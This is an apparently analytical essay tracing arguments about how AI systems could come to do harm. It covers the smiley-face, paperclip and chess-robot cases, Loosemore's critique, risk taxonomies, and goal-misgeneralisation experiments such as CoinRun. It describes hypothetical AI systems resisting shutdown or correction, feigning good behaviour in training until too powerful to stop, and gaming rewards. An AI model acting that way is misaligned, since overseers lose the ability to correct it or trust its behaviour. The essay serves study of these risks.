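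A machine whose goal is to help people might rebuild the solar system to solve a problem, killing the person who asked for the solution, if it failed to look far enough ahead. This would defeat the purpose, since the machine would be solving the problem only because that person had asked. Yudkowsky compares the mistake to putting on shoes before socks. He thinks that checking how much matter a plan affects would be enough to make the machine think harder, and that a machine able to rebuild the solar system would be clever enough to see the problem anyway.

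The same catastrophe could happen if the programmers made solving the Riemann hypothesis the machine's final goal. For them it was only a subgoal. They wanted somebody to be around to hear the answer, and they wouldn't have killed six billion people to get it. Copying only the subgoal into the machine would leave out these conditions. Yudkowsky says this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", but he thinks subtler versions of the idea are common among people who want to control machines. They worry that a goal that depends on context contains loopholes, so they prefer a fixed order, which removes the context that would have protected them.

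Greater intelligence would help a machine that had merely failed to look ahead, but it would not change the plan of a machine whose final goal was the proof, because the plan achieves that goal. Much of the later dispute comes from confusing these two cases.

### Typos, bugs and flipped bits

A machine that is certain of its final goals has a reason to protect them, as Bostrom later argued, and so to resist programmers who want to correct them. Yudkowsky therefore proposes that the machine treat its goals as guesses about what it ought to do. It would then treat a correction from the programmers as evidence, just as it would a new fact.

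The hospital planner shows why this might work. Suppose it is 90% sure that its score should count only cures, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the score should also subtract 50 points for each death. Plan A scores 100 either way. Plan B scores 180 if only cures count and −70 if deaths count too, an average of 155, so the planner would choose B. If it can ask the hospital's director first, it can choose B when only cures count and A when deaths count too, raising the average to 172. A planner that was certain would gain nothing by asking, so even a slight delay would be a reason not to ask.

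Yudkowsky applies a similar idea to accidents. If a machine is typing the word "friendly" and a stray q appears after the r, it should normally delete the q and carry on. He wants the machine to treat a programmer's typo, a buggy line of code or a bit flipped by radiation the same way, as interference between what people intended and what the machine does. A flipped bit could then turn the machine against people only if the machine accepted the altered goal as legitimate.

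This goes further than the checks NORAD added to its messages, which could detect a corrupted number but not a badly chosen one. It also depends on the machine's ability to recognise interference, which a bug or a flipped bit could damage too. Yudkowsky accepts that some of the content must be correct before the machine can find and repair the rest. Programmers would struggle to know in advance whether they had put in enough.

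He also suggested running the machine on hardware that always responds to the same inputs in the same way, with a "flight recorder" that stores every input and its exact timing. Engineers could then reconstruct the machine's state at any moment, look for the instant when it decided to hide something, or confirm that no flipped bit had affected it. Replaying the machine's whole history would take as much computing as the original run, so he thought only very rich projects could afford this. He thought the recorder would reduce people's anxiety far more than it reduced the risk. A cheaper version would write a readable summary of the machine's thoughts to storage that the machine couldn't alter.

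### Mistakes and intentions in Bostrom's lists

Bostrom included a version of the Riemann scenario, without the defences, in his 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival. Under the heading "Badly programmed superintelligence", he writes that people might mistakenly give the first superintelligence goals that lead it to annihilate humanity. He cites version 0.9 of Yudkowsky's document for further analysis. In version 1.0, Yudkowsky presents the scenario mainly as one that sensible design would prevent. The example may be older than either work, because a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credits Minsky with a similar one.

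The entry is fourth in a list of 11 ways intelligent life could suddenly go extinct, ranked roughly by probability. Bostrom puts it below the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, but above engineered viruses and asteroids. He offers the order as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim. He also dismisses Warwick's idea of a war between people and robots of roughly human intelligence as extremely unlikely.

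Another of Bostrom's lists covers futures in which an advanced civilisation survives but achieves very little of what would have been possible and desirable. A "flawed superintelligence" could cause this by taking over and pursuing faulty goals that its programmers gave it by mistake. A small group that controlled the first superintelligence could also choose its goals, and the future might then reflect only that group's values. This second case involves no programming mistake, because the machine does what its owners intend, but the owners may be mistaken about what is good. Bostrom gives the example of a government acting on mistaken religious or ethical convictions.

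Bostrom's list of extinction risks has separate entries for the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, listed first, and for accidents with it, listed sixth. Its only entry for superintelligence is a programming mistake, and he doesn't explain the difference. He may have thought that people able to choose a superintelligence's goals would rarely choose their own extinction, but he takes seriously the possibility that someone would maliciously release destructive nanotechnology.

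### Paperclips and smiling faces

In a 2003 essay, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", Bostrom introduced what became the best-known example of a harmful goal. A superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips turns the whole earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could end up without goals that are good for humanity if its creators decided it should serve only a select group of people, or if a well-meaning team made a big mistake in designing it.

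The essay is deliberately vague about how anyone would come to give a superintelligence such a silly goal, which makes the example easy to mock. The example is meant to show that a goal can be deadly to people even if it doesn't involve them. Wiener's bottle factory also made too much of something harmless, but its owner only went bankrupt, because the factory couldn't take over anyone else's property or stop him from closing it.

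In a 2008 book chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Yudkowsky described two ways programmers could get a machine's goal wrong. In a philosophical failure, they build the wrong thing, so nobody benefits even if they succeed. For example, idealists who believed communism would make everyone happy might have built a machine to bring it about. In a technical failure, the code runs exactly as they wrote it but doesn't do what they think it does. He said the border between the two is thin, because people often need technical understanding to work out what they want.

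He illustrates technical failure with a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network (a program that learns from examples) that the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. It did well on the researchers' photographs but no better than chance on new ones. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

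His more serious example concerns a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train a machine to recognise human happiness and then build the result into a superintelligence as its basic values. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes the exchange that followed. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the training used pictures of smiling and frowning faces. A tiny molecular picture of a smiley face might count as a smile, and the machine could then fill the galaxy with them. Even a million training pictures might not rule this out if none showed a molecular smiley face. The machine would seem to work during development, because it couldn't yet make such things.

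It's not obvious whether this is a specification error or a bug, since nobody wrote down a definition of happiness or mistyped anything. Yudkowsky adds that even a perfect detector of smiling human faces would lead the machine to produce as many such faces as it could. That failure would be a specification error.

### Harm that nobody programmed in

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. Like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, it would have a reason to resist being switched off. It would also have a reason to take other people's computers, because they might help it win more games. He wrote that these behaviours would occur "not because they were programmed in at the start", but because of the nature of systems that pursue goals.

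Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2001 about what he called convergent subgoals, which help with many different final goals. They include becoming more effective, keeping one's current goals and turning the solar system into computers. But he did not think they were a fatal problem. A machine whose final goals forbid a subgoal need not pursue it just because it suits most machines, and some machines won't have the subgoal in the first place. A machine whose goal is to shut itself down, for example, has no reason to try to survive.

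Omohundro and Yudkowsky may not have disagreed much, since Omohundro's warning begins with the words "Without special precautions" and Yudkowsky was describing a machine with many precautions. Both thought that a machine with no goal except chess would be a bad idea. With no penalty for stealing computers, a chess robot that already wins 99% of its games would still have a reason to steal more of them to win the rest. But the extra computers could add at most one percentage point, so a modest penalty could be enough to prevent the theft.

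The robot has no bug, and its designers did want it to win at chess. Leaving out everything else they cared about could be called a specification error, but correcting it would be harder than adding a missing term for deaths to the hospital planner. The designers would have to think of everything the robot might do to win that people would object to. If they forbade it to steal computers, it could still steal money to rent them.

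### Orthogonality and perverse instantiation

These arguments assume that a very intelligent machine could have a silly final goal. Bostrom defended this assumption in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that a machine's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a machine could be very skilled at these whatever its final goal.

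Bostrom argues that a machine could be extremely good at prediction and planning without being fully rational. This answers a philosopher who might object that there are moral truths and that any fully rational being would act on them. His answer seems right, and those skills are enough to make a machine dangerous. But his thesis is only about what is possible. How likely someone is to build a superintelligence with a silly or harmful goal depends on how engineers choose goals and how well they test the results.

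In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases in which a machine satisfies the criteria of its final goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. If the goal is to make people smile, the machine might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If the programmers rule out interference with facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead, it might implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

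Wiener had raised the same problem of literal obedience, but the machine Bostrom describes searches for the easiest way to satisfy the wording of its instructions. A machine that searches better is more likely to find a harmful solution that the programmers forgot to exclude, so a goal that was safe in a weak machine may become dangerous in a more capable one.

Bostrom argues that even a machine with a limited goal, such as making exactly a million paperclips, might keep building equipment to check its work, because it could never be completely sure that it had counted correctly. Each recount might cut the chance of error to a tenth, from 1% to 0.1% to 0.01%, but never to zero. This weakens a suggestion in Yudkowsky's 2001 document that a machine would have no reason to go on existing once it had finished a task that could not be undone. However, designers could make the machine stop by giving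 each recount a small penalty, which would soon exceed the benefit of counting again.

Bostrom also considers the objection that the machine would realise people hadn't meant this. He agrees that it might, but if its final goal is to make people happy, rather than to do what the programmers meant, it will care about their meaning only as a means to that goal. For example, it might behave as they wished until it was too powerful for them to stop.

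### Would it act on a mistake?

Hibbard found the story about smiley faces incoherent, replying in 2006 that Yudkowsky was imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He thought that interpreting people's words in context and balancing conflicting goals were part of intelligence, not extras that engineers might forget to include. He also doubted that people clever enough to build such a machine would give it control of the world without testing it.

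Loosemore, of Wells College, gives a more detailed argument. His main example is a superintelligence that is supposed to maximise human happiness and decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure. A superintelligence would know that many of its concepts are vague, that new evidence can overturn its beliefs, that its probabilities contain errors and that it often has to cut its reasoning short. Its programmers could point out that the drip resulted from such an error. Loosemore thinks the machine could carry on only if it treated its own conclusions as beyond question, a rule it would know to be false. He calls this rule the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

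The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published a longer version of the paper, in which Loosemore also argues that a machine that ignored such glaring evidence about the drip would probably have ignored glaring evidence many times before, during its development. It would have made too many blunders ever to have become superintelligent.

To test this, suppose the hospital planner counts only cures and somebody gives it new information. The table compares this planner with a second one whose goal is to do what the director wants. The second planner cannot ask the director, and it starts out 90% sure that the director cares only about cures.

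| New information | Planner that counts cures | Planner that serves the director |
|---|---|---|
| None | B | B |
| Plan B would cure only 80 patients | A | A |
| Its arithmetic is sometimes wrong | Checks the sums, then B | Checks the sums, then B |
| The director wants each death to count as much as 50 cures | B | A |

Both planners have good reason to correct a false belief about plan B or an arithmetic mistake, because either could lead them to a plan with a lower score. Only one planner's goal refers to the director's wishes. The other still chooses plan B even if it is certain that the director would be horrified, because its score doesn't depend on the director's opinion.

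So the planner that counts cures doesn't contradict itself, and it doesn't need to think it is infallible. The limitations Loosemore lists are ways a machine's beliefs or reasoning could be wrong. "Your goal is not what we intended" describes a mistake by the programmers, and a machine can accept it as true without having any reason to change its plan.

The argument about development fails for a similar reason. Accurate beliefs are useful for almost any goal, so a machine whose goal is to make paperclips can learn physics as well as one whose goal is to help people. It need not have ignored evidence in the past. Loosemore could more plausibly argue that a machine with a bad goal would usually do something alarming while it was still weak, and that the programmers would then correct it. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected many such early warnings, but by 2008 he was describing a machine that gives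 no warning because it is not yet powerful enough to do what would reveal the problem.

### Replies to the critics

In a 2011 paper that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky said that his critics were imagining a ghost in the machine, an agent that reads its code as instructions, sees that the programmers made a mistake and kindly does what they meant. But the machine has no separate good intentions with which to judge the code, so it will correct its programmers' mistakes only if they write code that makes it do so.

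Rob Bensinger, a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summed up the point in the title of a 2013 essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". He emphasised that programmers have to give the machine its goals before it is clever enough to understand what they really want. By the time it understands, it may have no reason to adopt their wishes and may be too powerful for them to change. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a machine to be safe because it is intelligent. But programmers could first build a machine that understands people well, without giving it much power, and only then set its goals by referring to that understanding.

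Stuart Russell described the underlying mathematics in a 2014 comment for the website Edge. If a system maximises something that depends on only some of the things it controls, it will often push the rest to extreme values. Suppose the hospital planner divides 100 nurses between surgery, which counts towards its score, and a children's ward, which doesn't. If every extra nurse in surgery produces even a hundredth of a cure, the planner will get its best score by assigning all 100 to surgery. It will do this even if it has information that people care about children, because each nurse it moves improves the score slightly.

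Russell's remedy, which he later set out in *Human Compatible* (2019), is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from them. This is close to Yudkowsky's 2001 proposal. Russell accepts Pinker's point that a good machine should interpret people's wishes in context, but treats this as something designers have to achieve.

Loosemore proposes his own remedy, "checking code", which would make the machine ask its programmers whether any plan was what they meant before carrying it out. Yudkowsky thought this an extremely good idea but warned that programmers could get the check wrong too. If they told the machine to maximise their satisfaction with its code, it might find that rewiring their brains worked better than improving the code. Loosemore objects that the machine would have to ask about the rewiring first, and says Yudkowsky simply assumes it would put efficiency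 above everything else.

Each of them is right about a different check. A machine that must get permission before every action cannot rewire anyone without permission, but one that gets points for approval will do so if that earns it the most points. In the passage that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky discusses points for satisfaction and doesn't mention efficiency.

Yudkowsky had imagined both designs in 2001, in a series of comic dialogues in which a programmer tells a machine to love its mommy and daddy. The machine decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. In one version, it takes his objections to mean that it should maximise his satisfaction, so it prepares to rewire his brain. In the last version, it first asks whether he meant the whole universe, reasoning that a ten-second delay would do far less harm than wrongly destroying the Midwest.

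Loosemore therefore shows that a careful designer could prevent some of these disasters, which Yudkowsky had never denied. He also concludes that "even the worst-designed" logical machine would never behave like the ones in these stories, but he doesn't show this. He argues that such a machine would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself to take account of as many considerations as possible. The machine might well improve its reasoning this way, but it would still have a reason to keep its final goal.

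### What each side assumes about design

Loosemore thinks his opponents go wrong by assuming a kind of machine he calls a Canonical Logical AI. It represents the world in statements built from clearly defined symbols, breaks its goals into subgoals, and acts to maximise a single number. He prefers a design he calls swarm relaxation, in which many small elements adjust to one another to satisfy many weak constraints at once. The constraints shape the machine's goals as well as its reasoning, so its behaviour doesn't depend on one explicit statement of its goals.

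He is partly right about his opponents. Omohundro, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell all have in mind a machine that maximises a fixed objective, and their conclusions are much less certain for a machine that doesn't. But their argument doesn't require the machine to reason in logical statements. The machine in Yudkowsky's smiley-face example is a neural network, which learns from examples and has no clearly defined symbol for happiness. The danger arises when the machine uses whatever it has learned as a fixed standard and searches very hard for things that meet it.

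Hibbard's puzzle was how a machine could be brilliant and yet unable to recognise a face. The explanation is that the machine could easily tell a smiley face from a human one, but the older network that supplies its goal could not. If the programmers updated the goal whenever the machine's understanding improved, the machine would no longer make this mistake. Hibbard proposed building in the learned values.

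Weak constraints would probably protect a machine against some single mistakes. If the hospital planner balanced a hundred considerations of similar weight, such as complaints, staff shortages and the wishes of patients' families, then forgetting one or flipping its sign would rarely change the planner's choice. The protection would be weaker if all hundred came from the same poor records, just as parts of a missile defence could fail together because they shared a design. Current neural networks resemble a weak-constraint design more than the logical one, and experiments would have to determine whether they can still learn harmful goals.

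Loosemore's evidence for swarm relaxation is that people are about seven billion existing examples of it, whereas nobody has built a logical machine with general human abilities. In the IEET version, he accepts that nobody has built a complete artificial mind of the swarm kind either. People are flexible, and they often ask what someone meant before doing something drastic. But they also show that someone can understand the purpose of a motive without sharing that purpose. Many people know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway. The comparison is imperfect because evolution has no intentions, but learning why the desire evolved has not made these people want more children.

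## Sorting the causes into mistake, fault and intent, 2015–2026

Loosemore argued that a superintelligence would notice when its plan went against its programmers' intentions. Even if he was right, this would be no protection against a machine whose programmers wanted it to do harm. Yampolskiy made a similar point in 2015, in what he believed was the first systematic classification of the ways an AI system could become dangerous. Later authors have classified the same dangers differently, and one of their schemes omits deliberately harmful design, the case that worried him most.

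### Yampolskiy's eight pathways

Yampolskiy classifies dangerous systems by when and why they became dangerous. A system can become dangerous before or after deployment, because of a deliberate act, a mistake, its environment, or a change it makes to itself (which he labels "independently"). The table has one of his examples for each of the eight combinations.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
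|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A programmer, a tester or even a janitor sabotages the software | A hacker reverses a sign, so a system for curing cancer tries to maximise cancer cases |
| By mistake | Designers give some factors too much weight in the system's score | The system hears "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach" |
| Environment | Astronomers receive a signal from space that contains a complete AI | A cosmic ray flips the single bit "responsible for its friendly nature" |
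| Independently | A system that keeps improving itself starts to pursue its own goals | A system learns bad behaviour from bad data, as IBM's Watson learned to swear |

Yampolskiy accepts that many problems, such as the reversed sign, would fit several cells, and says he put each one where it is most likely to occur.

His category of mistakes is broad enough to include disagreements about what a machine should do. One example is an AI that correctly enforces Sharia law for the Islamic State, which people in the West might consider malevolent. Another is an AI that correctly enforces liberal democracy for the West, which the Islamic State might consider malevolent. Both machines would do what their designers expected. The category also includes failing to build a system that people can correct after deployment, which deserves special attention because it would stop them from repairing the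 other mistakes.

Watson's swearing shows a weakness in the "independently" row. Somebody chose the data that Watson learned from, and Yampolskiy classes supplying unsafe data on purpose as a deliberate act. Whether the same behaviour learned from the same data counts as a human act or the machine's own therefore depends on whether someone intended it. Most current systems get their behaviour from training, so a large share of their faults could go in either row.

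### Is malicious design the most important cause?

Yampolskiy calls intentionally malevolent design the most important problem in AI safety, and he thinks a machine designed this way would be the hardest to defend against. He argues that somebody designing a harmful machine can include every other kind of fault on purpose, such as a wrong goal or resistance to correction. He says critics like Loosemore dismiss the dangers as side effects of particular designs that real systems may never use. That objection fails if someone designs a machine to be dangerous.

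He is right about the critics, but this shows only that some danger would remain if accidents turned out not to matter. It doesn't show whether malicious design is worse than accidents if both can happen.

The argument that a deliberate design can include every other fault implies that the worst deliberate design is at least as bad as the worst accident. But how much a cause matters also depends on how often it occurs. Suppose that 1,000 teams build powerful systems, one of them malicious. Each of the other 999 has a 1% chance of an accident that kills 100 people, so accidents kill 999 people on average. The malicious team has a 50% chance of success and kills 1,000 people if it succeeds, for an average of 500. Accidents then kill about twice as many people, although the malicious machine is ten times as deadly. With five malicious teams, the averages would be 995 deaths from accidents and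 2,500 from malice. These numbers are invented, but they show that the ranking depends on how many people would build a malicious machine and how often they would succeed.

Even comparing the causes by severity is less useful for the worst disasters. Bostrom's paperclip machine kills everyone, though nobody intended it to. A malicious design could not kill more people, but it could make them suffer more before they died.

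A malicious builder also has to get the machine to do what he wants. If he wants to kill only his enemies, he has to specify who they are, and he may get this wrong as easily as a well-meaning designer. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher John Searle, who found it easy to imagine someone programming robots to kill every recognisable human in sight. Such robots would need less careful instructions, but few people would want to build them.

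Fewer still could afford to build a leading system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing one from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That excludes nearly all lone builders but not governments, and Yampolskiy's main examples are military robots and cyber weapons. The cost also doesn't stop people, such as Yampolskiy's saboteurs and hackers, from altering a system that somebody else paid for. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone can download and run the models. The report notes that developers can't recall these models, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use them where nobody is monitoring. Yampolskiy's argument is therefore more plausible for people who maliciously alter a system than for people who build one.

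Yampolskiy's claim about defence is partly right. Unlike an ordinary bug, a saboteur may know which tests the developers run and plan around them. Shah and colleagues would similarly give the people who test safeguards against misuse extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in much more effort. But Yampolskiy himself notes that a machine with no malicious builder could also pass every test while it waits for a chance to take over.

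The balance may also change over time. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that more obedient machines are often easier to misuse. If they are right, Yampolskiy's ranking could be wrong while engineers still struggle to control their machines and become right once they succeed. They add that some techniques could in principle avoid this tradeoff, and that preventing misuse will depend especially on good governance. Yampolskiy wanted governments to make it a crime to create malevolent AI on purpose. This might deter a fraudster, but probably not someone who expects his machine to protect him from the law.

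### Structural causes

Butler and Cade both described people building dangerous machines because their rivals would otherwise get ahead. That doesn't fit well into any of Yampolskiy's cells, since the builders may know what they are doing, want no harm and make no technical mistake. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that analysts usually divided AI risks into accidents and misuse, which both direct attention to the last step before the harm. They proposed also looking at structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings in which people make their choices, which includes the rivalry Butler and Cade described.

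One of their examples is the railways, which some historians think helped to cause the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI might also help to cause a war if it became good enough at tracking missiles and submarines. A country that feared losing its nuclear weapons to a surprise attack would have a reason to use them early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

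What looks like a simple accident can also have structural causes. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

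Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether changing one person's behaviour would have made much difference to the risk. The answer may be no for the railways, but it is less clear for the Uber crash. One engineer who insisted on keeping the braking system enabled could have saved the victim, but the same pressures would have remained for the next decision. The crash is better evidence that accidents can have structural causes than that structural risks are a separate kind of risk.

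### Counting the risks that others list

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected risks from other people's classifications and needed a way to sort them by cause. They started with Yampolskiy's matrix, tried it on a sample and changed the categories where risks did not fit. After three rounds, they replaced his four causes with two separate questions: whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, and whether the result was intentional. They kept his question about timing.

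The newer scheme calls a result "intentional" if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so a machine's act can be intentional too. Yampolskiy's matrix puts a machine that deliberately pursues a harmful goal in the same row as one that has picked up swearing, but the newer scheme's questions separate them. The scheme also counts choosing poor training data as a human cause, whether or not the person meant harm.

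The latest version of the paper, from March 2026, covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the most recent expansion of the database added nine of those documents and about 200 risks. Slattery and colleagues could sort 1,480 of the risks by cause, with these results:

| Question | Shares |
|---|---|
| Who or what caused it? | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
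| Was it intentional? | Yes 35%, no 35%, other 30% |
| When did it arise? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

"Other" includes unclear descriptions and risks that fit more than one answer. The most common combination, at 18%, is intentional harm by a human after deployment, which is mostly misuse. Unintended harm by an AI system after deployment is next, at 14%. Intentional human acts before deployment, the group that includes malicious design, make up only 2%.

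These documents rarely list the danger that Yampolskiy considered most important. The figures measure how often people write about a risk, and Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each one is, so the low count is not evidence that he was wrong. The figures also depend on how finely a document divides its risks, since one that lists ten varieties of fraud adds ten entries, while one that treats malicious design as a single danger adds one.

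### Sorting by remedy

Shah, Dafoe and colleagues at Google DeepMind group risks by what would help prevent them. In misuse, the user is the adversary, so developers can restrict access and watch for suspicious requests. In misalignment, the AI system is the adversary, and developers should treat it like an employee they don't trust. Mistakes involve no adversary, and developers can address them with ordinary safety engineering. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations or AI systems, and preventing them often requires new norms or institutions.

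Their definition of a structural risk is stricter than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of a structural cause. It excludes any harm that changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls could have prevented. The emergency brake would have prevented the Uber crash, so the crash doesn't qualify, whatever pressure the engineers were under.

The scheme also leaves out malicious developers. Misuse and misalignment both involve harm that the developer did not intend. If the developer wants the harm, an obedient machine that kills people is neither misused nor misaligned, and it hasn't made a mistake. Shah and colleagues say that their list isn't exhaustive. The omission makes sense in a plan for developers who want to prevent harm, but it leaves the plan with no defence against malicious developers, the danger at the top of Yampolskiy's list.

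*International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of human control) and systemic risks. Systemic risks result from the widespread use of AI across society, and the two that the report discusses are effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. Neither is much like the arms races and nuclear crises that concerned Zwetsloot and Dafoe, despite the similarity between the terms "systemic" and "structural".

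### One case in five schemes

Suppose an attacker plants false records in a public medical dataset so that a hospital planning system trained on it will choose deadly plans for certain patients. A software company employee trains a system on the dataset without running the checks the company requires. The system passes its tests, hospitals buy it, and patients die. The table shows where this case would probably fall in each scheme and compares it with the case of a developer who builds a deadly system on purpose.

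| Scheme | Careless employee, poisoned data | Malicious developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | On purpose, by mistake or independently | On purpose |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse or accident, perhaps with a structural cause | Misuse |
| Slattery and colleagues | Human cause, intent depends on the description | Human cause, intentional |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment or mistake | No category |
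| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use or malfunction | Malicious use |

The schemes mostly agree on how to classify the malicious developer, though one leaves him out. They disagree about the poisoned data because the deaths resulted from an attacker who meant to cause harm, a careless employee, and a planner that did what it had learned to do. Slattery and colleagues would call the intent "other" if the description mentioned both the attacker and the employee.

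Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, this isn't quite misuse, because the attacker never gives the finished planner an instruction. The classification depends on whether the planner knows that its plans are harmful. It is making a mistake if it has only learned false facts about a drug, but it is misaligned if training has given it a tendency to choose deadly plans, even if that tendency is only an instinctive bias. An investigator could therefore identify both the attacker and the employee and still not know which of these is true.

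None of the five schemes has a separate category for negligence. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x risk dichotomy* suggests that negligent but unintended disasters fall between accidents and misuse, and takes the post's author to think they may account for most of the risk of catastrophe. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind plan, replies that "accident" need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

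A category for negligence would fit the employee's case, but it could hide why she was careless. If she skipped the checks because her manager had set an impossible deadline to beat a competitor, Zwetsloot and Dafoe would want to know about the deadline. If the company dismissed her but kept the deadline, her replacement would have the same reason to skip the checks.

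## Harmful goals learned in training, 2016–2026

A hospital planning system can learn a harmful goal from clean data, even if nobody attacks it and every employee runs the required checks. For most current systems, developers choose a reward, a number that measures how well the system has done, and the system learns its goal in training. Training selects a system that scores well on the training tasks, but systems with quite different goals may score equally well.

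Suppose developers reward the planner with the correct score, cures minus 50 times deaths. In their records, every deadly plan happens to include a certain drug, and no safe plan does. The planner could learn to maximise cures while avoiding either deaths or the drug. Either way, it would make the same choices in training and earn the same reward. At a new hospital, however, plan B, which cures 180 patients and kills 5, does not include the drug. The planner would still pick plan A if it had learned to avoid deaths, but would pick plan B if it had learned to avoid the drug.

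Developers could follow Wiener's advice to choose the right purpose and still end up with a planner that has a different one, because the reward depends only on what the planner does during training.

### Wrong rewards and wrong lessons

Sometimes the reward itself is wrong. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing it. The program steered the boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets whenever they reappeared, and scored about 20% more on average than human players. This is a specification error much like the ones Wiener described, although the program found the loophole by trial and error.

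In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) study systems that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In what they call goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the reward. They point out that such a system scores badly on the reward that trained it, whereas the boat scores very well. At the new hospital, plan B earns the planner −70 when plan A would have earned 100. Developers who kept calculating the reward after deployment could therefore detect the planner's mistake, but only after the deaths had occurred.

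Goal misgeneralisation doesn't quite match any of the causes the earlier writers described. The code has no bug, no part has failed, nobody intends harm, and the stated objective is correct.

According to Langosco and colleagues, public discussion of the idea goes back at least to 2016, when Yudkowsky and the researcher Paul Christiano wrote about it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed it at length in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They used the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Training would push such a system towards behaviour that earns a high reward, but its internal objective could be something else. They were especially worried about a system that understood it was in training. It might earn a high reward so that training would leave its objective alone, then pursue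 that objective later, much as Bostrom's superintelligence bides its time.

In 2022 Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann restated the danger in terms of modern training methods in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They argued that systems trained this way could learn to mislead people because this earns more reward, could acquire goals that carry over to new situations, and could then seek power as a subgoal. Bostrom had reasoned about superintelligent machines in general, but the paper started from methods that companies use, so researchers could test at least the early steps of its argument on existing systems.

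### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues gave what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin, the only thing worth points. The researchers trained a program for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the program still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

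A program that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained program got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline program got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come entirely from dodging obstacles better. Someone who saw only the success rate might conclude that the program was moderately good at collecting coins, when it probably hadn't learned to pursue them.

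To find out what goal the program had learned, Langosco and colleagues let it walk through the wall at the end of the level. It reached the wall 114 times and each time went through and kept going right, which suggests it had learned to go right rather than to go to the wall. But the part of the program that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. Two parts of the program had learned different wrong lessons, so it's an oversimplification to talk about "the goal" it learned.

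The problem was easy to reduce. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the program did much better. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering the coins across the rightmost 20% of each level was enough. The original 100,000 levels had also varied, but this variation didn't help because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

The problem was harder to fix in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they spread the cheese over a larger area in training, the program still used the corner as a guide unless the area was quite large. In both games, the researchers knew which coincidence to break because they had created it. Wiener's point about safe failures applies here as well, since developers can't break a coincidence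 they haven't noticed.

Another of their programs learned to treat a subgoal as a final goal. It earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it always made sense to pick up a key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the program made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. McCarthy had advised designers not to copy this habit from people, but this program acquired something similar in training without anyone copying it.

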